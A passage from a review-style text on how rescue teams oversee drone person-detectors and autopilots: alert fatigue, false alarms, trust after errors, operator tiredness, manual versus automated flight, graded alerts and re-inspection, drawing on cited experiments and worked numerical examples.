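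Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms works badly if the operator can't tell which alarms are true. Suppose 75 per cent of the alarms are true and the operator answers 75 per cent of them at random. The operator then misses a quarter of the real problems the system flagged and makes the right decision on only 62.5 per cent of the alarms. Answering every alarm would be right 75 per cent of the time and would miss none of those problems.

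In a large search, few reviewers would match their response rate exactly to the share of alerts that are correct. The 10,000-image survey produced about 500 alerts, of which about 1.7 were correct, so a reviewer who did this would open only one or two, even though opening an alert takes seconds. Matching is more likely later, when a search manager has ten doubtful marks and each needs another drone flight. If past marks of this kind were right about one time in five, the manager may feel that two flights are enough. But if all ten marks look equally promising, there is an 80 per cent chance that neither flight visits the one that shows the missing person.

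Operators can sensibly choose among alerts when they have other information about them. For example, it makes sense to check a mark near the person's last known position before one on the far side of a river. Bliss and colleagues' result is therefore a concern when operators skip alerts because they have already answered "enough" of them, rather than because of what they know about those alerts.

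The result also helps to separate the causes of alert fatigue. If an operator's response rate follows the expected share of true alarms, doubt about the alerts is a more likely explanation for missed responses than tiredness. More precise alerts should then restore the response rate, but rest probably wouldn't.

### Where false alerts did less harm

In the cry-wolf effect, false alarms lead people to ignore true alarms or respond to them late. Experiments with pilots and students support this effect, but evidence from working air traffic controllers does not. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, examined 495 alerts that warned controllers of two aircraft getting too close. About 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored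 true alerts or responded to them more slowly.

Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. An unanswered alert may therefore mean that the operator has already dealt with the problem rather than stopped paying attention. The same can happen on a live search when the pilot sees a hiker on the video and starts turning the drone before the detector draws its box. This would look like an ignored alert in a log that records only clicks.

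The controllers had advantages that most drone operators lack. They were professionals who watched both aircraft continuously on radar, so they could often judge an alert from what they already knew. More than half of their alerts were true. A squinter, by contrast, sees each hillside for the first time, and nearly every alert is false. The study shows that false alerts do not always produce a cry-wolf effect, but it gives little reason to expect that rescue operators will avoid one.

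Repeated alerts are a separate problem from false ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to alerts in electronic patient records. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when a larger share repeated earlier ones about the same patient. But when the clinic introduced a new reminder, acceptance of it did not decline over the following months.

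Ancker and colleagues attribute this pattern to the effort of picking out useful alerts among many uninformative ones. The pattern does not fit the idea that people simply become numb to a familiar alert over time. Clinicians also had good reason to dismiss a reminder they had already considered and rejected.

Drone surveys can create the same kind of repetition. In the mountain rescue surveys that photograph every point six to nine times, one boulder can produce up to nine false alerts. A reviewer has no reason to study the same boulder each time and may soon start dismissing alerts on grey shapes out of habit. They could then dismiss an alert for a hiker in a grey jacket sitting a few metres away. Merging alerts that fall on the same spot on the ground would remove most of the repeats without hiding anything new, although someone should still see more than one view if branches partly cover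 the spot.

### Does a detector have to be 70 per cent reliable?

An often-quoted rule is that an automated aid should be right at least 70 per cent of the time. The rule comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), a review of earlier experiments. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) write that automation improves performance above 70 per cent reliability and may harm it below that level.

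Reliability can mean the share of all cases in which an aid is right, whether or not it raises an alert, but that figure doesn't distinguish false alerts from misses. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, both imperfect aids were right on 48 of 80 trials, or 60 per cent. The aid with false alerts announced every failure, while the aid with misses announced only a fifth of them, and students responded to the two aids very differently.

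The measure is even less useful in a search, because nearly every image is empty. In the 10,000-image survey, the detector classifies about 95 per cent of the images correctly, well above the limit, but only about one alert in 300 is correct. If the limit applied to precision instead, the detector would have to raise fewer than one false alert in the entire survey, which hardly any detector that finds people could do.

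Whether an alert is worth checking depends on how much work the check takes and how valuable a correct alert is. A precision of one correct alert in 300 is good enough for zooming in on a mark, but far too low for sending out a ground team. At 20 seconds per check, a reviewer spends an hour and 40 minutes for each correct alert. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses three in ten correct alerts, this rises to about two hours and 25 minutes for each one recognised. Most teams would gladly spend that long to see an image of a missing person who may still be alive. Sending four people to every alert, with a 45-minute walk each way, would take 1,800 person-hours for each correct one.

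The experiment in Herzegovina supports this reasoning. Only 7 per cent of the detector's marks were correct, but reviewers who saw them still found slightly more people than reviewers working without them. They were worse, however, at finding a man the detector had missed.

The 70 per cent limit is more plausible for someone who is flying. Besides taking up 20 seconds, a false alert then draws the pilot's attention away from the aircraft and the rest of the video. In the simulated missions, busy pilots did worse with either error-prone alarm than with none. A drone pilot who has to watch the battery, the wind and the radio might therefore do better with live alerts switched off, as long as someone else reviews the images soon afterwards. The limit still wouldn't be enough to decide this, because the harm depends on how many alerts come per minute and how quickly the pilot can dismiss them.

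### How trust changes after a mistake

Yang and colleagues measured participants' trust in an automated aid after every decision. Seventy-five participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. Later, in each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before. The aid then suggested an answer, and participants could change their choice. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

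A wrong suggestion reduced trust more than a correct one increased it. Trust fell further when the participant's final answer was also wrong. It also fell slightly further when the participant had answered correctly before seeing the suggestion, although that difference could be due to chance. Trust rose most when the suggestion was correct and the participant's first answer was wrong.

If rescuers react in the same way, their trust will depend on what an alert leads to as well as whether it was right. A squinter who dismisses a marked tree stump in five seconds may hardly remember it, but the same mark may reduce trust much more if it sends a team on a long walk in the rain. False alerts on obvious rocks may also do more damage than those on shapes that anyone could mistake for a person.

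A single dramatic success can make a team trust the software too much. If the software marks a missing walker whom several people overlooked, the team may remember that find for years, even if the software marked thousands of rocks in other searches. Reviewers in a search seldom hear about misses, unlike the participants in the picture experiment, who learned the correct answer every time.

People also judge some misses more harshly than others. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants sequences of ten images with people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people a detector had supposedly found. Müller placed the highlights by hand to control the errors. Each experiment had 33 new participants, who rated the detector's performance from 0 to 100.

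Participants gave an average rating of 95 when the highlights covered everyone. The average fell to 66 when the highlights missed someone who was relatively hard to see, and to 54 when they missed someone in plain view. Even when the missed person was barely visible, the rating was only about 70. A rescue team that tests a detector on volunteers under bushes may therefore judge it harshly for misses that most human reviewers would also make.

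The harsher rating for a miss in plain view is often justified, because such a miss suggests that the detector will fail on easy images too. The detector's failure to spot the searchers in Nara was a warning of this kind. But participants were also influenced by how much danger the missed person was in, which had nothing to do with detection. They gave an average rating of 36 when the person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 when the person was far away and off the tracks, although Müller had told them beforehand that the system could not judge danger. Rescuers may likewise judge a detector more harshly for missing someone at the edge of a cliff than for missing someone in the car park, even if both were equally easy to see.

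In another of Müller's experiments, participants rated false alarms more favourably than misses, at 79 on average compared with 65. The tasks differed, so this does not necessarily contradict the finding that false alerts do more harm. Müller's participants could see each error easily and had nothing else to do, whereas the students with the joystick had to act on every alert while doing another task. Danger also explains much of the gap in ratings, which nearly disappeared for people and objects off the tracks and more than 40 metres from the train. A team may therefore consider a detector with many false alerts good and still be slow to act on its alerts during a busy flight.

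### Tired operators

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022), Wilson, Long and colleagues studied 22 US Army drone operators, most of whom had already been on duty for more than 12 hours. Each operator spent an hour controlling the camera of a simulated drone and searching for a particular person in a busy civilian area. An automated aid also raised alerts about armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or reject each alert before it disappeared. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other half.

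The two main trust questionnaires showed no difference between these groups. Wilson and colleagues then divided the operators by how tired they said they were. On a separate measure of trust, the more accurate aid scored 0.4 points higher than the less accurate one among the least tired operators, 1.4 higher in the middle group and 5.0 higher among the most tired. Tired operators seemed to trust a good aid more and a poor aid less.

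This is weak evidence because the 22 people were split into six groups. The operators also rated their tiredness after the mission, so a frustrating aid may have made some of them feel more tired. Wilson and colleagues wanted a rested comparison group, but no one would volunteer on their only free day of the week. The results concern trust, so they can't show whether tired operators answered fewer alerts.

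Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, found that participants in simulated surveillance with several drones depended less on the automation as the session went on. According to Wilson and colleagues, this happened when the automation was less reliable. Performance was related to how participants felt at the time, but not to their lasting personality traits. Highly distressed participants did worse when the task was more demanding.

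Tiredness is only one possible reason for such a decline. The participants may have needed time to discover how unreliable the automation was, in which case they had good reason to rely on it less. Repeating the same task may also have made them less attentive. A break in the middle of the session would help distinguish these causes. If their reliance on the automation recovered after the break, tiredness or repetition would be the more likely cause, and if it stayed low, they had probably learned to distrust the automation.

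Other research has found that tired people depend more on automation. Wilson and colleagues suggest that fatigue may increase or decrease reliance depending on whether operators think the automation saves work or adds it. A tired squinter might save effort by assuming that no one is in the images the detector left unmarked. A tired pilot might ignore the alerts because checking them feels like extra work. Rest is a better remedy than a new threshold in both cases, but a search manager can't assume that a tired operator will always make the same kind of mistake.

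### Camera alerts for people overboard

ISO 21195 is the international standard for man-overboard detection systems. Some ships use cameras to detect falls, and the crew check the alerts. The mixture of causes may be very different for the crew than for a squinter. If a ship's system raises one false alert a day and someone falls overboard once in ten years, the crew see about 3,650 false alerts for each real fall, about 12 times the ratio in the 10,000-image survey.

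At 20 seconds each, checking those alerts takes only about 20 hours over the ten years, so lack of time is unlikely to be the main problem. Repetition and a justified expectation of another false alert matter more. An officer could serve on the ship for years without seeing a correct alert and still have to treat the next one as possibly real, because the ship moves further from the person with every minute of delay. Reviewers with 1,377 marked images have fewer false alerts to check, but they may have to check them all in one day.

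## How does manual control of the aircraft and camera affect oversight?

Pilots who steer a drone by hand overlook more of what its camera shows, because steering takes attention away from the images. An autopilot frees that attention, but it may leave the pilot slow to notice a problem and unsure what to do about it. Manual control is still useful because a pilot often has to fly closer than an ordinary survey route allows to tell whether a mark is a person or a rock.

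### What steering costs the search

*Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) measured how steering a simulated military drone affected pilots' other tasks. Eighteen student pilots, all licensed, flew missions of 50 to 70 minutes with ten legs each. At the end of each leg, they inspected a building and reported what stood around it. On the way, they searched the ground for a small camouflaged bunker and monitored four gauges. In one mission they steered by twisting a joystick, and in another they typed in the coordinates of the next building and the computer flew the drone there in a straight line.

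| | Steering by hand | Automated flight |
|---|---|---|
| Bunkers that came into view | 72% | 100% |
| Bunkers found, out of those in view | 66% | 90% |
| Bunkers found, out of all | 47% | 90% |

The pilots who steered by hand strayed from the line, so more than a quarter of the bunkers never appeared on the screen, and they overlooked a third of those that did. Search planners can use a flight log to see where the drone went and send it back to fill the gaps, but the log doesn't show what the pilot overlooked.

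If every hand-flown pass had a 47 per cent chance of finding a bunker, whatever happened on earlier passes, it would take four passes to match one automated flight. That is optimistic, because a bunker that is hard to see on the first pass will probably be hard to see on the next. The pilots also strayed 61 per cent further from the line in the second half of the mission than in the first, perhaps because they were tired or had begun to favour watching over steering.

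Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, repeated the experiment with one drone and with two, and offered small cash prizes for the best performance. The table shows the share of bunkers that pilots found, counting only those that came into view.

| | Steering by hand | Automated flight |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | 76% | 92% |
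| Two drones | 52% | 79% |

Each group had only 12 pilots, and the difference with one drone could be due to chance. The difference with two drones is clearer. Pilots supervising two automated drones found about as large a share of the visible bunkers as pilots steering one by hand. They still noticed fewer gauge failures than pilots supervising one automated drone (83 per cent compared with 93 per cent).

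Steering in these simulations was easier than in a real search. The pilots controlled only the drone's heading, while the computer held its speed and height, and there was no wind. A rescue pilot flying by hand also has to judge the distance to the treetops and correct for gusts, so steering may take even more attention in the field. But the simulated drone flew at 70 knots (130 km/h) and could not stop, whereas the pilot of an ordinary rescue drone can hover and look at the picture for as long as the battery allows.

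The bunkers also lay along straight lines between known points, which suits an autopilot. A missing hiker may be beside a stream that winds through a wood, where a pilot who follows the water by eye sees more than a drone on a straight course. The Norwegian crews who began with a quick sweep from high up found people faster. The simulations support automated flight for covering a sector evenly, but they provide little evidence about the hasty search that comes before it.

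The experiments also do not show how much a second crew member would help. According to Wickens and colleagues, US Army crews at the time had one person to fly the aircraft and another to work the camera, look for targets and tell the pilot where to go. The experiments gave both jobs to one person and had no two-person crew for comparison. A second person could watch the screen without interruption, but the two would have to make sure they were talking about the same shape on it.

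### What happens when the pilot zooms in

An autopilot helps less once the pilot has found something to inspect. In Wickens and Dixon's experiment, pilots took 7 to 10 seconds longer to deal with a gauge failure if it happened while they were inspecting a target than if it happened in ordinary flight. Neither automated flight nor an audible alarm shortened the delay. Handling both tasks at once took pilots at least as long as doing one after the other would have. Wickens and Dixon conclude that inspecting a target took up nearly all of the pilots' attention.

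In a live search, a pilot who has zoomed in on one mark may be slow to react to the next. The zoomed camera also shows only a small patch of ground, so even an attentive pilot will miss anything outside it.

Pilots may narrow their attention partly by choice. In the later experiment, which offered cash prizes, pilots with an audible alarm caught almost every gauge failure, even during inspections. Wickens and colleagues suggest that these pilots divided their attention because of the prizes, and would otherwise have finished one task first. If so, telling rescue pilots to keep track of new alerts during an inspection might help. But this comparison is between two experiments with different pilots, and a sound is easier to notice than a second mark at the edge of a screen.

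### Stepping in after automated flight

People who watch automation do a task can lose track of what is happening and struggle to take over when it fails. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A pilot who steers by hand knows which way the wind is pushing the drone and how close the ridge is, because both affected their last few joystick movements. After 20 minutes of automated flight, the same pilot may have to work these things out from the map and instruments before acting, while the battery runs down or the drone moves away from the spot that needed attention.

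Someone who checks the screen regularly, and so isn't complacent, can see that the drone has stopped over a wood and still not know whether it is avoiding a tree, waiting for a signal or about to turn for home. Without knowing why it stopped, they can't judge whether to wait or take over.

Pilots in the bunker experiments did better under automated flight, but the autopilot flew every leg perfectly, so nobody had to take over from it. The experiments therefore can't show how much harm automation does when it fails.

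#### Ten Swedish drone professionals

*Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi et al., 2024) tested how well experienced search and rescue personnel keep track of several automated drones. The ten participants came from the Swedish police, sea rescue and other emergency organisations, and had 2 to 22 years of experience. Each supervised two simulated searches of about ten minutes, in which a group of drones automatically flew parallel lines.

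The researchers froze the screen without warning and asked participants questions. Some tested what they had noticed, such as which drone had raised an alert. Others tested whether they understood the current situation, such as how much battery a drone had left, or could predict what would happen next.

| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What the participant had noticed | 53% |
| What the current situation was | 47% |
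| What would happen next | 63% |
| All questions | 54% |

When the researchers asked the ten participants which drone had caused an alert, between two and seven answered correctly, depending on which part of the display the question concerned. A pilot who doesn't know which drone raised an alert can't send the right one back to look. This is a serious weakness in people who do such work for a living, although they had only a short training session on an unfamiliar system. Some other questions, such as one about the colour of the latest message, mattered less to a search.

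The study shows that watching drones fly themselves is not enough to keep track of them, even for ten minutes. But nobody flew the same searches by hand, so it can't show that automation caused the low scores. A pilot steering several drones at once would probably have known even less.

The participants were frustrated that when a warning appeared, they could only order an emergency landing or abort the mission. One wanted to stop a drone manually over a possible sighting to investigate. Another wanted to choose between sending a drone home and landing it immediately. Some thought four or five drones would be manageable, but that is an opinion, not a measured limit.

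In one of the two searches, the map also showed where the missing person was most likely to be. Participants liked this, and one wanted to start the search from the most likely area instead of following the planned lines. Ahlskog and colleagues report higher trust with this map, but only one of their 12 statistical tests on trust showed a difference, which could easily happen by chance with that many tests.

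#### Novices, experts and a robot in a tunnel

Knowing when to intervene is itself a skill. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied it with a simulated tracked robot that explored tunnels on its own. The 27 participants watched the robot in four scenarios and could intervene once in each by marking a point on the map for it to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation after each intervention and compared how much of the tunnel the robot explored with how much it explored when nobody intervened.

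The 11 novices intervened earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. The 11 people with moderate experience and the five experts gave it more time to solve the problem, and intervened closer to the moment when it was actually stuck. On average, the robot explored more after these two groups intervened than it did alone, but there was no significant difference after a novice intervened.

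Novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experts (6.8), while people with moderate experience rated theirs at only 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants did not answer this question. A search manager who asks for a volunteer to supervise an automated drone may therefore get someone who is confident but performs no better than the autopilot.

In three scenarios the robot got stuck, which anyone watching could see. In the other, it kept moving, but at a junction late in the mission it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it hadn't. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and the robot did better alone than with human help. A drone can also waste a flight while the picture on the screen looks normal, for instance by repeating a strip it has already photographed or by leaving a gap between two lines.

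These results are less certain than they appear from the reported statistics. There were only five experts, and Jiang and colleagues appear to have analysed each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people, which makes differences between groups look more reliable than they are. Participants could also intervene only once per scenario, so some may have waited to avoid wasting their chance, whereas a rescue pilot can take over more than once. The robot was also on the ground, where waiting another ten seconds is usually safe, but waiting that long may not be safe when a drone is drifting towards a cliff.

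#### Two hours with little to do

Automated flight can also make the work too easy to hold a person's attention. Wohleber et al. had 131 people do surveillance with several simulated drones for two hours under a deliberately light workload. Their accuracy on the harder of two tasks declined over time, especially when the automation was less reliable. In Wickens and Dixon's shorter, busier missions, pilots found about as many bunkers in the second half as in the first.

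This difference is weak evidence that some steering keeps a pilot alert, because the missions also differed in length and in almost everything else. The pilots who steered by hand also missed far more bunkers than those who didn't. If boredom is the concern, changing the person at the screen after an hour is safer than having them steer.

### What it takes to check an alert

Suppose the detector marks a warm shape between two bushes during a live flight. The pilot stops the programmed route and descends from 100 metres to 50, so an adult lying down spans about 40 pixels on a common thermal camera instead of 20. If a branch covers part of the shape, the pilot circles to see it from the side. Zooming in with the visible-light camera may then show a jacket, or lichen on a warm stone. Finally, the drone climbs back to its route and continues.

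If inspecting each alert takes 90 seconds, 40 alerts take an hour of flight that covers no new ground, using up two 30-minute batteries. At the pace O'Neill gives for mountain rescue surveys, the drone could have photographed three or four 500-by-500-metre squares in that hour.

Moving the aircraft takes most of the 90 seconds. In Wickens and Dixon's simulation, once the drone was circling a target, pilots needed only about 15 seconds to examine it and report on it. If an operator can use a zoom camera at survey height to tell in 15 seconds whether a shape is a person, checking 40 alerts takes ten minutes. The aircraft then needs to descend only for shapes that remain doubtful.

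#### When is an inspection worth the flight time?

Inspecting a mark is worthwhile when it is more likely to find the person than searching new ground for the same time. Suppose an hour of new flying would cover a sector with a 10 per cent chance of containing the missing person, and the crew would find a person there seven times out of ten, giving a 7 per cent chance of success. Forty inspections in the same hour would do equally well if each mark had about a 0.18 per cent chance, or 1 in 570, of being the person, assuming the pilot always recognises a person on inspection.

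If the new sector has a 40 per cent chance of containing the person, an hour spent searching it has a 28 per cent chance of finding them. Spending the hour inspecting marks would be equally worthwhile if each mark had a 0.7 per cent chance, or about 1 in 140, of being the person. In the 10,000-image survey, about one alert in 300 was correct, so inspecting such alerts from the air would be better than searching the poor sector but worse than searching the good one.

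The pilot can make each diversion of the drone more likely to find the missing person by first looking at each mark on the screen. Suppose one of 300 marks is the person, and a quick look rules out 270 obvious rocks and sheep but keeps the right mark. Each of the remaining 30 then has about a 1 in 30 chance of being the person, and inspecting them takes 45 minutes instead of the seven and a half hours needed for all 300. This saving depends on the quick look not ruling out the person, but people shown a detector's marks in Herzegovina overlooked or dismissed at least one in five of the correct marks.

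#### Shortcuts under pressure

A pilot with a quarter of the battery left and six unchecked marks can't spend 90 seconds checking each one. To save time, the pilot can radio the coordinates of an unchecked mark to the search manager, or dismiss the mark and fly on.

When most alerts are false, pilots are likely to get into the habit of dismissing them, since dismissing an alert is usually right and saves a minute and a half each time. They are more tempted to accept alerts when there are few of them, particularly if the family is waiting at the base and the light is failing. The same pilot might inspect the first ten alerts of the day thoroughly and only glance at the last ten, although the missing person is no less likely to be among the last ten.

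This follows from the drawbacks of each choice, but none of the experiments described here measured it in a rescue crew. The crew can also postpone the decision by saving the position and returning with a fresh battery or a second drone. A drone that re-inspected marks automatically would free the pilot from steering but still use flight time.

### Leaving the operator something to decide

Designers could save time by letting the software choose the response and asking the operator only to approve it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how limiting people to approval affects their sense of responsibility. The experiment involved flight decisions for a delivery drone, not person detection.

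The 274 participants, recruited online and presumably with little drone experience, watched ten short videos from a simulated drone. In each video, the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather or a broken camera. The video then stopped, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A support system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

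In the first nine videos, the correct action was always among the remaining actions. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced a failure. They then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also had a weaker sense of having caused it and felt less able to understand the situation. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another.

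Accuracy followed the same pattern. Participants with one option made better and faster decisions, which is unsurprising because the only action left was the right one. Reducing six options to two did not help significantly. The support system removed the most unsuitable actions first, so participants may have been left with the hard part of the choice.

Participants rarely rejected all the actions, doing so in only 22 of about 700 decisions even in the group with one option. This was sensible in nine of the ten videos, but it shows that a "reject" button may add little when it leads to no other action. A rescue operator who could only confirm or ignore an alert would be in a similar position. Buttons for flying closer or saving the mark for later would give that operator a useful way to act on doubt.

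Faas and colleagues measured how responsible participants felt after a simulated crash that hurt nobody. The participants had no images to search, so the experiment does not show that people who feel less responsible check less carefully. A volunteer looking for a neighbour's child may feel responsible even when the aircraft and camera need little manual control. How responsible a person feels does not determine who is legally responsible.

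The support system was also right in all of the first nine videos, which made the single option look better than it would with a person detector. Removing the operator's choice improves decisions when the software is nearly always right, but when a detector marks 300 rocks for every hiker, the operator is there to judge which detections are real.

### Which jobs to automate

The evidence is strongest for automating the flight along a survey route. This lets pilots focus more on the images and keeps the drone on course, and both effects were large in the simulations. Software should also return the drone to its route after an inspection. In the bunker experiments, pilots who steered by hand had to find their course again after every target, while the automated drone resumed it without their help. When flying one drone, pilots asked to see their instructions again about half as often with automated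 flight as with manual control.

A person should decide what a mark shows and whether it justifies a detour, since both depend on information the detector doesn't have, such as what the hiker was wearing and which sector is next. The person also needs a quick way to stop the drone and look, which the Swedish professionals asked for. The tunnel experiment suggests that people with some experience can improve on an automated route when they take over at the right moment, but it gives less support for letting a newcomer override the route whenever the drone pauses.

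Whether to automate the camera is still an open question. Pilots in both bunker experiments could tilt it by hand in every condition, so the results apply only to steering the aircraft. A camera that sweeps from side to side by itself might show more ground, but it might also move a half-hidden person off the screen before the pilot recognises them.

None of these studies tested an autopilot failure after a long, uneventful flight, when the pilot has to save the drone and remember where the last uncertain detection was. The out-of-the-loop problem would matter most to a rescue team in that situation. A useful test would count the people a crew misses in the minutes after taking over from an autopilot, and compare that with the number the same crew misses over the same ground when it has been flying manually.

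## Which alert designs and working arrangements help?

Three measures are promising, but the evidence for each is thin: sorting alerts by likelihood, sending the drone back for a second look, and having someone search the images before seeing any marks. Of the experiments in this section, only the one in Herzegovina tested a measure on rescuers and counted the people they missed. It showed reviewers the detector's marks while they searched. The other evidence comes mainly from students, radiologists, online participants and a drone that worked without an operator.

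A measure helps a search if it reduces missed people or wasted checks without increasing the other. Some measures only trade one for the other, such as raising the alert threshold, which reduces wasted checks but increases missed people. Operators' opinions are a poor guide to whether a measure helps, because a display can make their work feel easier without helping them find the missing person.

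### Showing how likely an alert is

With a yes-or-no alert, the operator learns only that the detector's score has passed the threshold. A graded alert also shows roughly how high the score is, for instance with red boxes for high scores and yellow for lower ones. In the 10,000-image survey, the three invented thresholds would divide the marked images into three groups.

| Score | Images of the person, on average | False alerts | Time to check at 20 seconds each |
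|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | 1.2 | 50 | 17 min |
| Between high and middle | 0.5 | 450 | 2.5 h |
| Between middle and low | 0.2 | 1,000 | 5.6 h |

A yes-or-no alert at the middle threshold combines the first two groups, and the reviewer needs about 2.8 hours to check them all. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores sees about 70 per cent of the marked images of the person in the first 17 minutes. Someone who checks every mark will see the same images either way, so grading helps when time may run out or when an early find could save a life.

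Reviewers may treat the lower groups as empty, although these contain more than a third of the marked images of the person. Only about one image in 43 in the top group shows the person, so "check first" would be an accurate label for that group, but "probable person" would not.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared three types of alarm in a simulated baggage check at an underground station. Students had up to nine seconds to decide whether an X-ray image contained a forbidden item, such as a knife. The yes-or-no alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The third type hid every image that the software classified as safe.

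The software was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Each student worked at one of these accuracy levels and judged 100 images with each type of alarm. There were 18 usable datasets, six per level.

At 90 per cent reliability, the yes-or-no alarm displayed "Danger" on about 34 images in 100, of which 27 contained a forbidden item. The graded alarm split the same 34 into 27 marked "Danger", of which 24 contained a forbidden item, and 7 marked "Warning", of which 3 did. This gave the students more information, but their sensitivity (d') was lower, at 1.87, than with the yes-or-no alarm (about 2.8) or for the software alone (2.56). At 70 and 80 per cent reliability, the two alarms did not differ significantly.

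The students could have ignored the difference between "Danger" and "Warning", so the poor result must come from how they used the grades, or from chance. Zhou suggests that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion. Zhou also recommends graded alarms for less reliable software, but bases this mainly on ratings and interviews, since the graded alarms did not improve performance. The sample was small, and Zhou excluded one participant for doing worse than the software, even though a harmful alarm could cause that result.

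The experiment also didn't test the main advantage of grading in a search, which is that reviewers can start with the most likely images. The students had to judge the images one after another. Forbidden items appeared in 30 per cent of the images, and simply following the software gave good results when it was most reliable. A rescue reviewer can't simply follow the software when nearly every alert is false.

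### Sending the drone back for a second look

A drone can also use the score to decide where to look again. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, describe a simulated search system with two thresholds, which works as follows:

1. The operator chooses the drones' height and speed and the two thresholds, which can differ between easy and difficult terrain.
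2. Each drone flies parallel lines over its area while the detector scores possible people.
3. If a score is below the lower threshold, the drone flies on and the operator sees nothing.
4. If a score is between the thresholds, the drone scans further around the object. The operator gets an alert that expires after a while and can look at it if there is time. The drone dismisses the object unless a new score passes the higher threshold.
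5. If a score passes the higher threshold, on the first or a later look, the drone stops and waits for the operator to accept or reject the alert.

The re-scan saves the operator's time but uses flight time. Suppose there are 100 doubtful marks, one of which is the missing person, and a second look raises the score above the higher threshold for 70 per cent of people and 10 per cent of other objects. The operator then has to check about 11 marks instead of 100. But there is a 30 per cent chance that the drone discards the mark that is the missing person, and the operator will then miss it unless they looked at the first alert before it expired. If the discarded marks were saved, a reviewer at the base could still find the person.

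Drones that stop for likely objects can overload their operator. If six drones each stop once every two minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds per alert, the alerts take up all of the operator's time. Any further alert leaves a drone hovering and using its battery while it waits.

Barr and colleagues tested adding an advising program to this system. The program suggested up to three actions at a time, such as checking a particular alert, freeing a stuck drone or changing a threshold. Participants supervised six drones in a simulated town, with 18 to 20 people to find in 20 minutes. Each completed two searches with the advice and two without. With the advice, they found 20 per cent more people and the drones covered 26.2 per cent more of the area.

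The two-threshold system was running in all of these searches, so the trial can't show whether re-scanning helps. The evidence that the advice led to more finds is also modest. The p-value of 0.04 is from a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Most participants worked in technology or studied computer science, and all had some experience with video games, so the results don't show how a rescue team's own volunteers would respond.

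In one of the computer simulations in the same work, Barr and colleagues imitated the recorded behaviour of eight operators and changed both thresholds partway through the search. Raising the thresholds led to the most finds for five operators, leaving them unchanged was best for the other three, and lowering them was best for none. An operator with about 20 people to find and little time may do better with fewer, stronger alerts, but when only one person is missing, a higher threshold may remove the only alert for that person.

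#### Re-examining warm spots in a forest

Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2021) tested automatic re-inspection outdoors in *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests using airborne optical sectioning*. Their drone takes a series of thermal images as it flies over the trees. Onboard software aligns the images at ground level and combines them. Branches and leaves blur because they appear in a different place in each image, while a warm body on the ground stays sharp. The detector then searches the combined image.

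When the detector finds a possible person, the drone can change its route to photograph that spot from other positions. The software combines the new images with the earlier ones and scores the spot again before the drone reports it. This works better than scoring the same photograph twice, because a new position lets the camera see through different gaps in the canopy.

The drone found 38 of 42 people in 17 field experiments. It found 30 of 34 on fixed routes and all eight with re-inspection. Average precision was 86 per cent on the fixed routes and 100 per cent with re-inspection. Eight people are too few to show that re-inspection improved recall, because a drone that finds 30 of every 34 people would find all eight more than a third of the time.

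These experiments are better evidence for re-inspection than the town simulation, since the forests and the people were real. But the drone made its own decisions, so the experiments did not measure whether re-inspection helps an operator. A rescue team would also want to know how much flight time the drone spent on warm stones and animals.

### Who should look first, the person or the detector?

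A reviewer can search each image before seeing the detector's marks, see the image and marks together, or open only the marked images. These arrangements lead to different mistakes even with the same detector.

If reviewers search an image before seeing the detector's marks, the marks cannot draw their eyes away from the rest of it. *Who Goes First?*, by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool. Answering first did not make them slower overall.

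Looking at a photograph before seeing the automated marks may therefore keep reviewers from accepting wrong marks but also make them reject correct ones. A reviewer who has just judged a photograph empty has to admit a mistake to accept a mark on it. A rescue team could avoid this by having a second person judge the marks on photographs the first reviewer found empty.

The results from Herzegovina give a rough idea of how well this order could work. Unaided reviewers there found 66 per cent of the volunteers, while the detector marked 90 per cent and reviewers recognised at most four in five of its correct marks. If the detector and the reviewers missed people independently, reviewers who looked first and then checked the marks would find about 90 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because someone under a bush is hard for both to detect. Reviewers who saw the images and marks together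 found 72 per cent.

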